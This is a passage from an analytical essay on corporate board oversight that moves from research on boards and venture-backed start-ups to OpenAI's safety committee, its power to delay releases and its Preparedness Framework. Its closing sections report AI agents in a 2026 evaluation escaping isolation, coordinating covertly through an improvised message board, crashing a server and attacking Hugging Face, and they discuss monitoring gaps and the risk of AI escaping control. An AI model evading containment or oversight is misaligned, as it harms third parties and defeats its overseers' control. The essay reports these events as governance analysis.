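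Studies of whole countries disagree as well. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter found in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (2010) that US companies cut back on risky investment after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, compared with companies abroad. The act changed so much at once, including executives' personal liability for the accounts, that boards may have had little to do with the decline. Fauver and colleagues found in *Board reforms and firm value* (2017) that companies across 41 countries became more valuable after board reforms. Neither result has much bearing on a single launch, but the second makes it hard to claim that stronger boards generally reduce value.

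### How much monitoring, and by whom

Some later researchers have tried to explain the conflicting results by looking for a middle level of monitoring. *Too much of a good thing* (2016) argues that research spending rises with board monitoring up to a point and then falls, and that the turning point depends on the directors' experience. This would reconcile much of the evidence. But people who want more monitoring and people who want less could both accept it, because they can still disagree about whether most companies have passed the peak.

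Later work on acquisitions offers more support for strong boards. Han and Martin (2025), in *Board effectiveness and internalization benefits*, examined 675 purchases of foreign companies by US listed companies between 1998 and 2016. The stock market generally reacted better to buyers that did a lot of research. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Want to unlock value from intangible assets abroad?*, buyers needed an effective board to get the full benefit. The researchers judged effectiveness by whether the board had outside directors and a chair who wasn't the chief executive, and whether directors had managed businesses abroad, owned shares and had enough time for the job, without sitting on too many other boards.

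So research-heavy companies can do well with independent boards, at least when the directors are knowledgeable and not overworked. That is compatible with the 2011 finding if lack of time was the main problem there. This evidence concerns acquisitions, on which boards are normally at least consulted and which they usually have to approve. Acquisitions are also very different from product launches, because companies make large ones only occasionally and can spend months on one, whereas an AI developer may release something every few weeks.

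Todd Milbourn and Kingsley Wabara asked whether the character of directors matters. Their paper, which they summarise in *Religiosity, Higher Purpose, and the Effectiveness of Intense Board Oversight* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), uses the same definition of intense monitoring and separates religious directors from the others. Religious directors on intensely monitoring boards were less likely to replace a chief executive based on one year's performance, but more likely to do so based on two years'. They were also associated with less earnings management. Excess pay was clearly lower only where the lead independent director or most of the committee chairs were religious too.

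The researchers think religious people have a stronger sense of higher purpose, which makes them more patient. They count directors as religious if they studied at a religious institution or have a degree in divinity. This measure is crude, because many people attend a Catholic university for its good business school. The more useful idea is that two boards can watch a chief executive equally closely but differ in how long they wait before acting.

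They also found that boards of every kind were slow to act. Boards differed in how readily they replaced the chief executive only once the company had trailed the stock market by at least 5 percent. This finding concerns dismissal, a board's most drastic power, and doesn't correspond to any level of involvement in a launch. The authors take from the 2011 study that monitoring lowers value and ask what might soften the effect, so the paper isn't an independent test of that claim.

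### Who tells the directors things

In *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board* (2015), Faleye studied boards on which the chief executive was the only employee. Such boards made up 36 percent of the sample in 1998 and 70 percent in 2011. The independent directors on these boards, which look strict on paper, lose regular contact with other senior executives and hear about the business mainly from the chief executive, whom they are supposed to check.

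These companies' operating profit, as a share of assets, was 0.78 percentage points lower, against an average of 9.7 percent, and their value ratio was 4.2 percent lower. The differences were largest where outsiders would find the company's projects hard to assess and had little useful advice to give. Weak companies might have removed executives from their boards in response to poor results, but Faleye points out that this type of board became more common every year, while average profits fell and recovered twice. That argument addresses the general trend, but it doesn't rule out that, within any given year, the weaker companies were quicker to change.

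The dispute at OpenAI fits Faleye's explanation quite well, since the outside directors got their evidence through Sutskever, who was both a director and an executive. If Altman had been the only executive on the board, they might have had no such way to get it. But a board seat doesn't by itself make an executive candid with outside directors, since Brockman also had one and took Altman's side.

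Faleye's result is relevant to whether directors hear about launches, because other executives on the board can tell them about a launch that the chief executive hasn't mentioned. It suggests that informing directors helps a company, or at least that cutting off their sources of information doesn't help. It doesn't support giving executives most of the board seats.

Chen measured how much advice a board gives by counting the outside directors who run other companies, since they know what a chief executive's job involves. In the 2009 data from Faleye and colleagues, companies with more of these directors made better acquisitions but also paid their own chief executives more than expected, which is consistent with the idea that good advisers make lenient monitors.

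James Westphal surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors for *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999). Directors with social ties to the chief executive gave advice more often, and the extra advice was linked to better company performance. Westphal found little sign that friendship led to less monitoring, which fits poorly with the theory that boards have to trade monitoring for advice.

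The survey is relevant to consultation because it covered conversations in which the chief executive kept the decision. It is some of the best support for the friendly board, but friends may not judge accurately how strictly they monitor each other. Good performance also makes relationships friendlier. Westphal tested for performance for shareholders, which doesn't show how friendship affects safety. A director who is comfortable telephoning the chief executive might raise a safety worry early or might let it drop.

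### What happens in board meetings

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) is the only one of these studies that looks directly at how boards handle decisions. It uses the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake to record every topic that came up over a year and what the directors did about it.

The boards asked for more information or a later update on 8 percent of topics, and took the initiative on 8.1 percent, by changing a proposal or making their own. They voted against the chief executive, fully or partly, only 2.5 percent of the time. But they did at least one of these things at 63 percent of meetings, so the typical board was paying attention while leaving management to run the company.

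Directors choose between projects in Adams and Ferreira's model, but these boards almost never did, because executives brought them a single proposal in 99 percent of cases. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that directors had no influence, since executives may drop a proposal they expect the board to reject, or change it during the discussion. Still, boards that regularly overrule management must be rare, at least among companies like these.

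The 2011 working paper version describes individual cases, some of which resemble a launch decision. One company lost a major strategic partner. Its chief executive kept the board up to date on talks with possible replacements, picked one, and then explained the choice to the directors. The board voted only once, two meetings later, on the legal papers. On the five-level scale, the directors had notice of a very important decision, perhaps with a chance to comment, and their later approval was a formality. Another board spent part of two meetings working out which employees should get a company car, and rewrote the policy.

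Only about a third of the business matters that came before the boards studied ended in a decision, and the rest were updates. Directors were most active on audits, contracts and staff benefits. If AI companies are similar, their directors could be busy all year with approvals and still have very little to do with products.

Other cases show that boards with the same formal power can differ in how firmly they use it and how much they know about what they approve. Two boards thought their company's annual budget was far too high. One made the chief executive rewrite it. The other backed down when its chief executive replied that cutting the budget would be close to a vote of no confidence. Two boards also had to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One accepted a single total without learning what it included. The other asked who would qualify and whom the company would hire instead,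 and approved the plan at the next meeting once it had the answers.

These findings may not apply widely, because the sample is tiny and the state wholly owned nine of the companies, so they weren't listed companies in the usual sense. The government appointed the directors and paid them between $185 and $350 a meeting, which gave them little financial reason to start an argument. Investors with their own money in a company might push harder. The minutes also leave out telephone calls and private conversations, in which a chief executive may do most of the consulting. But few companies let researchers read their minutes, and researchers can learn more from them about how boards treat information than from counting committees.

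At one company the chief executive was good at starting projects and bad at running daily operations. The board regularly received figures on those operations, but when the figures became bad enough, the chief executive stopped reporting them. Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts this, but withholding the figures didn't protect the chief executive for long. After many months the directors agreed that they had the wrong person and let the chief executive know, and the chief executive found another job. The company announced an ordinary resignation and thanked the chief executive.

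## Studies of venture-backed private companies

Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies, and their partners often sit on the boards. HKUST Business School (2015) describes these boards as far more hands-on than those of listed companies. The best evidence suggests that this close involvement helps companies, even though any harm it caused should be easy to find here. However, that evidence comes from studies of investors' travel times and directors' deaths, and none of the main studies records which launches a board heard about beforehand.

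### Who controls a start-up's board

Founders usually control the board at first, and investors usually control it later. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2020) reconstructed the boards of 7,780 US start-ups between 2002 and 2017 from regulatory filings, a commercial database and manual searches. The average board had 4.5 members: about two investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors.

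After the first round of venture financing, executives controlled 48 percent of boards, investors controlled 20 percent, and neither controlled the rest. After the second round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break ties. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62 percent of boards.

Ewens and Malenko think independent directors with the deciding vote mediate between founders and investors, who tend to disagree about when to sell the company or whether to replace the chief executive. A company that only wanted a director's advice wouldn't need to give that person the deciding vote. The pattern of appointments also fits this explanation. Companies were 19 percent more likely to have a tie-breaking independent director when one of their first investors had a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely when their investors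 had backed the same founder or chief executive before.

A mediator of this kind may not help much with a risky launch. If the founders and the investors both want the imagined chatbot out by Wednesday, the mediator has no dispute to settle, and nobody on the board has the job of thinking about the users.

Counting seats can also mislead about who controls a board. The study treats a board as controlled by entrepreneurs if executives hold exactly half the seats and investors hold fewer. OpenAI's board would have met that definition in November 2023, yet it fired the chief executive when another executive on the board sided with the outside directors.

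Founders of venture-backed start-ups have gained power relative to their investors. Investors controlled the board after the second funding round at 60 percent of the start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, but at only about 25 percent of those that first raised it in 2013. This shift came as more venture money became available and cloud computing made many start-ups cheaper to launch. AI developers now need enormous sums for computing, which by the same reasoning should give investors more control, but a company that many investors want to fund can refuse to give it to them.

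### When investors can visit more easily

Companies with attentive investors tend to do well, but that could be because good investors pick good companies. An ideal test of whether the attention itself helps would randomly change how involved investors are after they have invested. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) approximates this test by using new airline routes that shortened investors' trips to companies they had already funded.

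One example is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose investor, Flagship Ventures, was near Boston. In 1988, Delta introduced a direct flight between the two cities, where the fastest route had previously included a stop in Chicago. The researchers compared the changes in Anesta's patents with those of companies whose investors had not gained a faster route.

The rise in patents might have come from a boom in Salt Lake City in 1988. Systemed, another drug company there, is a useful comparison because its investor was in New York, which already had direct flights to the city. If Systemed's patents had risen too, the cause would probably have been the boom. The researchers adjusted in this way for conditions in the company's city and the investor's city in every year.

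Their data cover 22,986 companies from 1977 to 2006. New routes shortened the journey for 1,131 pairs of investor and company, by an average of 126 minutes for the round trip. Afterwards the companies produced 3.1 percent more patents, and each patent received 5.8 percent more citations from later ones. The chance of listing on a stock exchange in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point, and the chance of a successful exit by about 1.4 points. (An exit is a listing or a sale of the company, which lets early investors cash out. The study counted only sales above $25 million.)

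Several details make other explanations of these results less likely. The companies were not already improving in the year before the new route, and most of the effect appeared one to two years after it. Faster travel helped when it connected a company to its lead investor, who normally does most of the monitoring, but the researchers found no effect when it connected a company to one of its more passive investors. The results also held for routes that airlines introduced because they had merged or opened a new hub, and airlines are unlikely to have introduced those routes because of a single start-up.

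Bernstein and colleagues did not observe the visits themselves, which is the weak point of their study. They surveyed venture capitalists instead, and 83 percent of respondents agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit a company more often. The 306 respondents were alumni of three universities and made up only 14.5 percent of those who received the survey. In one check, which allowed for booms in a particular industry and city, the results for listings and exits fell just short of statistical significance. The patent results remained significant, so the evidence that contact helps innovation is a little stronger than the evidence that it helps companies reach an exit.

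A direct flight makes it easier for an investor to visit the company, talk to its staff and give advice, though it adds no votes. An investor who also sits on the board can then use existing powers with better information. Under the economic theory of friendly boards, chief executives might respond to closer attention by saying less. If they did so here, the benefits of easier access outweighed the loss of information.

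The airline study makes it hard to argue that outsiders who spend more time at a company generally hinder it, but it can't show that more visits would have changed what OpenAI's directors knew about ChatGPT.

More contact is not always worth the cost. The researchers roughly estimate that, before the new flights began, investors would probably not have gained enough from extra visits to justify hiring more partners to make them.

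### When a start-up loses an investor director

Airline routes affect a whole venture capital firm's access to a company. In *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, Ewens and Sosyura (2023) instead studied what happened when an individual director died. They reconstructed the boards of more than 18,000 start-ups and compared those that lost an investor director with others funded by the same venture capital firm. This removes much of the effect of some firms being better than others at choosing companies. They excluded suicides because a start-up's troubles might have contributed to them.

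Losing the venture capital firm's director raised a start-up's chance of failing within three years by 6.7 percentage points, against an average failure rate of 31 percent, and lowered its chance of a successful exit by 9.6 points. These effects are large, especially since the firm kept its board seat and filled it with somebody else.

The main reason seems to be difficulty raising money. After the director's death, start-ups were 17 percent less likely to raise another round, and those that did took about four months longer. The original director knew other investors and could vouch for the company, and a replacement couldn't easily do the same.

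Losing a director had no detectable effect on new product launches, hiring or the replacement of chief executives. Directors may still matter to launches, because a replacement director or another board member may have done that part of the job equally well. The study also measured whether a start-up launched products, which is little evidence of whether anybody had checked them properly.

### How many investors, and what kind of director

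Correlation Ventures, a venture capital firm, analysed more than 31,000 exits between 1998 and 2017, and its co-founder David Coats reported the results in Xconomy's *Too Many Venture Capital Cooks in the Kitchen?* Investors' average return on a financing round was highest when the board had two venture capitalists on it, and rounds with four or more did worse than rounds with fewer. In Series A rounds, which usually come when a company is trying to turn its product into a working business, rounds with three also did worse than rounds with fewer.

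Coats thinks executives at these companies spend too long managing the board, and that more investors bring more conflicting agendas. This is plausible, and crowded boards are common. In the last decade of the data, 28 percent of the financings that reached an exit had four or more venture capitalists on the board. But boards with no venture capitalists also did worse than boards with two or three, so the figures don't support keeping venture capitalists off the board.

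The pattern remained after the firm adjusted for investment stage, industry and period, but many other explanations are possible. A struggling company may need money from many investors, several of whom then insist on a seat, so the crowded board could be a result of the trouble. Coats says that cutting a board from five venture capitalists to three would not necessarily raise a company's returns. The firm also promotes itself using its database, so it has some interest in finding striking patterns there. Finally, the analysis measures what investors earned, which can differ from how well the company did.

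Venugopal and Yerramilli (2024), in *Non-Executive Directors at Early-Stage Startups*, studied what kind of outsider sits on the boards of 30,205 start-ups that had reached Series A. Only 34 percent had appointed a director from outside management by then, and most of those chose someone who had not invested in the company.

| Outcome | Start-ups with an outside director, compared with those without | Start-ups with an investor as outside director, compared with those whose outside director had not invested |
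| --- | --- | --- |
| Later funding | More | More |
| Patents | More | Fewer |
| Chance of an exit | Higher | Higher |
| Type of exit | More often a stock market listing | More often a sale to another company |

The directors' backgrounds may explain some of this. Among directors who had not invested, 29 percent had experience with patents and 24 percent had been entrepreneurs, compared with 11 percent and 4 percent of the venture capitalists. The venture capitalists more often had experience taking a company public or selling one. So an investor who takes the only outside seat on a small board may keep out someone who knows more about inventing things.

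These results are compatible with the airline study, in which closer contact with an investor led to more patents. That study followed companies whose investor became easier to reach, whereas Venugopal and Yerramilli compared companies that appointed different people.

They also had a harder time establishing cause and effect. Like Faleye and colleagues, they used instrumental variables, in their case the number of experienced directors and executives in the start-up's city. They adjusted for lasting differences between cities, but a city that gains executives may well gain customers, engineers and investors too, and any of these could help a start-up without the board doing anything. The data came largely from websites that the public contributes to, so successful companies are probably over-represented. The finding that investor directors make an exit more likely is also statistically weak.

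### How chief executives handle their boards

For their 2017 study, Sam Garg and Kathleen Eisenhardt sat in on venture board meetings in Silicon Valley and interviewed chief executives, directors and other executives several times. Garg describes the results in an article about the study.

The chief executives who were good at making strategy with their boards first talked to each director separately and gave each one a particular role. In formal meetings they proposed a single plan instead of asking directors to choose among several, much like the executives in the Israeli minutes. They brainstormed about strategy in separate meetings, without reports on day-to-day operations. Finally, they used politics, such as winning over particular directors or getting someone outside the company to endorse the plan.

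One company that worked this way settled on a new strategy in four months. A large listed company later bought the business at a premium and cited the strategy as a reason for the price. At another company, the chief executive did none of this. Two directors resigned, and a third said, "I'm still not clear on what the CEO is really thinking about". Two years later the company had lost half its online traffic, and the board had replaced the chief executive. These are a few cases, and many things besides board meetings could have determined the outcomes. But one chief executive switched to the better methods during the study and got better results, which slightly strengthens the evidence for them.

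Garg calls this approach "divide and conquer". It gets good advice from busy directors, some of whom have interests in rival companies, and keeps the chief executive in charge. Garg's earlier thesis, *Decoding the CEO-board relationship* (2011), describes such chief executives as reversing the usual relationship, so that the directors in effect work for them.

That may be excellent for strategy but bad for oversight. If only the chief executive knows what every director has heard, the directors can't easily spot a contradiction. McCauley complained that Altman had misreported her view of Toner, which is an example of what can go wrong if her account is right. A written notice of each launch, sent to all the directors at once, would give them at least one shared set of facts, and it needn't take time from a strategy meeting.

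### Theranos and FTX

Theranos, a private company, sold blood tests that it said its own analyser could run on a small sample. In a March 2018 complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018) alleged that the analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's published menu, and that Theranos also used other manufacturers' machines. A jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, Sam Nunn, Bill Frist and James Mattis among the board's past members, most of whom were best known for their work in government or the armed forces. The complaint is about what investors were told, so it doesn't establish what the directors knew, but any of them could have asked which machine ran each test before patients relied on the results. Acting on the answer might have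 been harder, because Holmes held a majority of the votes until she settled with the SEC, according to its *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018), and a majority shareholder can normally replace the directors.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, barely had a working board. After it went bankrupt in November 2022, its new chief executive, John Ray, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Fortune (2022) reported from his filing that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange’s New Management* quotes an April 2023 report by the new management that described board oversight as "effectively non-existent". According to the report, the group had no internal audit, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had ignored advice to improve controls. A rule requiring notice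 of new products would have been useless at FTX, because such a rule works only if directors read the notices and meet to discuss them.

People remember these two companies because they collapsed, so the cases can't show how often an uninformed board leads to disaster. Many start-ups with inattentive boards have presumably done fine. But like Blue Bell, the two cases show that investors can lose a great deal of money when boards leave executives unsupervised.

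### Contact, seats and control

Much of the disagreement about venture boards comes from conflating how many investors sit on a board, how much contact they have with the company, and how much they know about it. Four investors who skim the papers before a meeting may know less about a company than one who visits every month. The evidence on contact is the strongest, and it favours involvement. Much weaker evidence suggests that having more investor directors has a drawback.

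The effect of control over decisions is the hardest to judge. Ewens and Malenko show who held control but don't measure whether it helped companies do better. Venugopal and Yerramilli cite Cumming's earlier finding that companies were more likely to be sold, and less likely to list, when investors controlled the board and could replace the founder as chief executive. Investors may have used that control to push for a quick sale, or may have asked for it at companies they already expected to sell. None of these studies directly tests Fred Wilson's warning about boards that meddle.

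This research gives some support for telling the board about a launch a week ahead, because notice is a form of contact. It doesn't show that having the board vote on every launch helps or does harm.

### From start-ups to very large companies

The effect of the new airline routes on patents was several times larger at early-stage companies. In an afternoon, an investor can meet most of the staff of a 15-person start-up and see the product, but at a company with thousands of employees the investor might get only a tour and a presentation chosen by executives. Directors of a large AI developer would need to arrange other sources of information, such as test reports or regular conversations with the people who run the tests.

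Investor directors also help start-ups largely by finding them more money, and a developer as large as OpenAI needs fewer introductions to investors. Board involvement may be less of a burden at a large company too. A founder can spend a morning writing two pages for the board, but a large company has staff who could do it, and much of the material should already exist if somebody has tested the product properly.

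Of everything in these studies, the measures of success apply least well to a large AI developer. Patents, funding and exits are reasonable ways to judge a start-up whose failure mostly hurts its founders, employees and investors, but they leave out harm to everybody else, as do most of the economic models.

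## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to delay releases

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, OpenAI's outside directors had no reliable way to learn of releases in advance. Since September 2024, executives have had to brief a committee of directors on major models, and the committee can delay a release. Its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. Most of its work is confidential, so its powers are much better documented than its use of them.

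### How the committee got its power

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after firing and rehiring Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (formerly Sony's general counsel) and Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command, joined in June.

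This first committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its directors could hear from the people who ran OpenAI's safety work, which was an improvement on 2023. But the committee also included the chief executive, whose decisions it was examining, and people who worked for him.

The committee first spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. As a result of the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman, Taylor and the employees left.

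Executives now had to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major model releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until executives had dealt with its concerns. It would also get regular reports on the testing of current and future models and on problems found after release. It had already looked at the test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

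On the five-level scale, this arrangement combines notice with a power to delay. But the announcement doesn't define a "major" release. It also doesn't specify how far in advance the directors must be briefed, so executives could brief them the evening before a launch and still keep the promise.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised into its present structure, in which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee.

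Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so the directors can stop a model that passes OpenAI's own tests.

The memorandum also commits the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. That would be stronger than a power to delay, because a release would have to wait for approval even if the committee never met. The memorandum doesn't explain how the approval right works, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

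According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. On other matters, they balance profit and public purpose. The mission-only rule also covers the committee's decisions. On Adams and Ferreira's theory, directors bound to a mission in this way are the kind who most need compulsory notice.

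### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's board appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. But the two boards have almost all the same members, so in practice the directors mostly supervise themselves.

Kolter is an exception, because the committee's chair is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all the Group's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. But if executives don't tell the directors about a release, these rights don't ensure that Kolter learns of it.

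A less noticed part of the California Attorney General's memorandum could help the committee more. It lets the Foundation ask OpenAI Group for staff, research and access to models, free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore seek its own analysts to test a model instead of relying on a summary from the executives who want to release it. But the Foundation's board would have to be willing to insist, and most of its members also run the company that would bear the cost.

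One advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear about OpenAI Group's products and plans as part of their ordinary work, which would have helped the outside directors of 2022. But a director who has just approved a sales plan may then have to decide whether to stop the product it depends on. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties from outside lawyers and the Group's own chief compliance officer. This training probably makes little difference to a director who is reluctant to delay a valuable product.

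### Following Astra through the procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. The latest version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that significantly increases an existing danger reaches the "High" threshold and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that creates a new kind of danger reaches the "Critical" threshold and needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

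Astra, a model OpenAI was developing in summer 2026, is a good example to trace, although OpenAI has published only some of what happened at each stage.

OpenAI starts by running automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, so that the results are closer to what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. This group is separate from the board of directors and from the Deployment Safety Board that reviewed GPT-4. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study.

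OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

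For a model this capable, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI's executives make the decision and can reject the recommendation. The directors' committee oversees that decision and can require further safeguards or halt the release.

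The committee would learn most from the advisory group's own recommendation, because an executive who has just overruled the group may not describe its objections accurately. OpenAI promises in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so the directors can ask for that record instead of relying on screenshots, as their predecessors did in 2023.

Astra also exposed a gap in the framework. If a model has Critical cyber abilities, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't specify any. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to slow Astra's development and told the White House it planned to delay the release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week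 pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and stricter rules for the work on Astra that continued. The largest planned training run stayed on hold.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should already have had. The objection is fair, but the safeguards were substantial. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing as the work it covered. OpenAI also presented the safeguards as additions to the framework. A company can reasonably learn as it goes, but directors can't easily check whether executives are following a standard that the executives are still writing. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve the company's criteria for launching models, so the directors had good grounds to insist on seeing the new standard before Astra's release.

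### Releases outside the framework

The framework applies to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. This includes new frontier models but excludes many other product launches.

| Release | Does the framework apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A new frontier model for the public | Yes. |
| A new feature or product on an existing model | Only if the change is big enough to make the earlier safety reports out of date. |
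| A smaller version or minor update | Only if its abilities increase unexpectedly. |
| A partner's product using an OpenAI model | The list of covered releases doesn't mention partners. A product on a model OpenAI has already assessed would usually fall outside. |
| A model's weights | Yes, if releasing them makes the earlier safety reports out of date. |
| Use inside OpenAI only | Yes for agents that are a large advance in ability, and for models near the Critical threshold. Most other internal use falls outside. |

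The Safety Advisory Group, not the directors, decides doubtful cases. It would have had to decide on the 2022 test of GPT-4 in India, because GPT-4 was a new frontier model but Microsoft was the company giving users access to it.

The framework also covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The imagined chatbot that sometimes gave dangerous answers about suicide would fall far below that threshold. In 2022, ChatGPT would probably also have fallen outside the framework, since its model was unlikely to cause harm on that scale. The procedure is much better suited to assessing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid than to making sure directors don't first learn about a product on Twitter.

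The committee's own responsibilities are broader. Kolter told O'Brien that they include AI's effect on mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The directors could therefore consider the answers about suicide, but nothing published guarantees that anyone would tell them about a new product built on a familiar model. Preventing another surprise like ChatGPT's launch would require a separate rule based on who can use a product.

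In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the European code. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, but violating the new document can bring penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain points out that the new document is narrower. It mostly covers external releases and makes outside testing optional.

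OpenAI has already faced one public dispute over whether it followed its own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. California's attorney general had not announced a finding when the article appeared. Whether or not the accusation is correct, the committee ought to hear before a launch about any disagreement over what the company's safety rules require.

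### What is known about the delays

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

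Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. His reference to a "final review" also suggests that major releases wait until the committee finishes reviewing them, which would make its power closer to approval than to delay. But in the quoted testimony, he didn't identify the models, explain what worried the directors, or say how long the delays lasted. The committee may have stopped two dangerous releases, or it may only have been waiting for executives to complete paperwork.

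As with the Israeli boards, counting refusals probably understates the committee's influence, because an executive who expects it to ask for missing test results has a reason to get them beforehand.

Kolter testified before the announcements about Astra, so the two delays he mentioned can't have come from that model's problems in August and September. At the end of September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

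Neither that report nor OpenAI's August account of its training pause mentions the committee. Perhaps the executives acted before the directors needed to, which would reflect well on the executives but would not be evidence about the committee. The directors may equally have pressed for the delay in private. The White House official's remark to Axios shows that OpenAI told the government about its plans for Astra, and it would be odd if the directors had heard later.

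### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the year's most serious incident, and it didn't involve a release. According to a timeline in Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and other sources, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

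OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

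The date the directors found out isn't public. They can hardly have known that OpenAI was behind the attack before the company did, and Reuters reported that OpenAI took about a week to find out. It would be more useful to know whether anyone told them about the message board, the June warning or the crashed server. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, so the directors were involved afterwards.

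A power to delay releases could not have prevented the break-in, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. The approval right in the California agreement might have applied, since it covers safety and security actions, not only releases. But the directors would have needed to know that the evaluations were going wrong. A rule like Boeing's on reporting serious incidents to directors addresses this problem more directly than a vote on launches.

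OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all training runs and tests in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of the kind that rewards a model for good results. It was still working on a framework for this. Directors would be able to read such documents months before there is a release to discuss.

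California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case could reveal what the company told its directors and when, as Musk's lawsuit did for the events of 2022 and 2023.

### A new director, three dismissals and a bad report card

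In 2023 Helen Toner wanted an AI safety expert on the board but couldn't get one appointed. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he joined because he believes AI could soon become capable enough to escape human control permanently. He puts the risk at roughly 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

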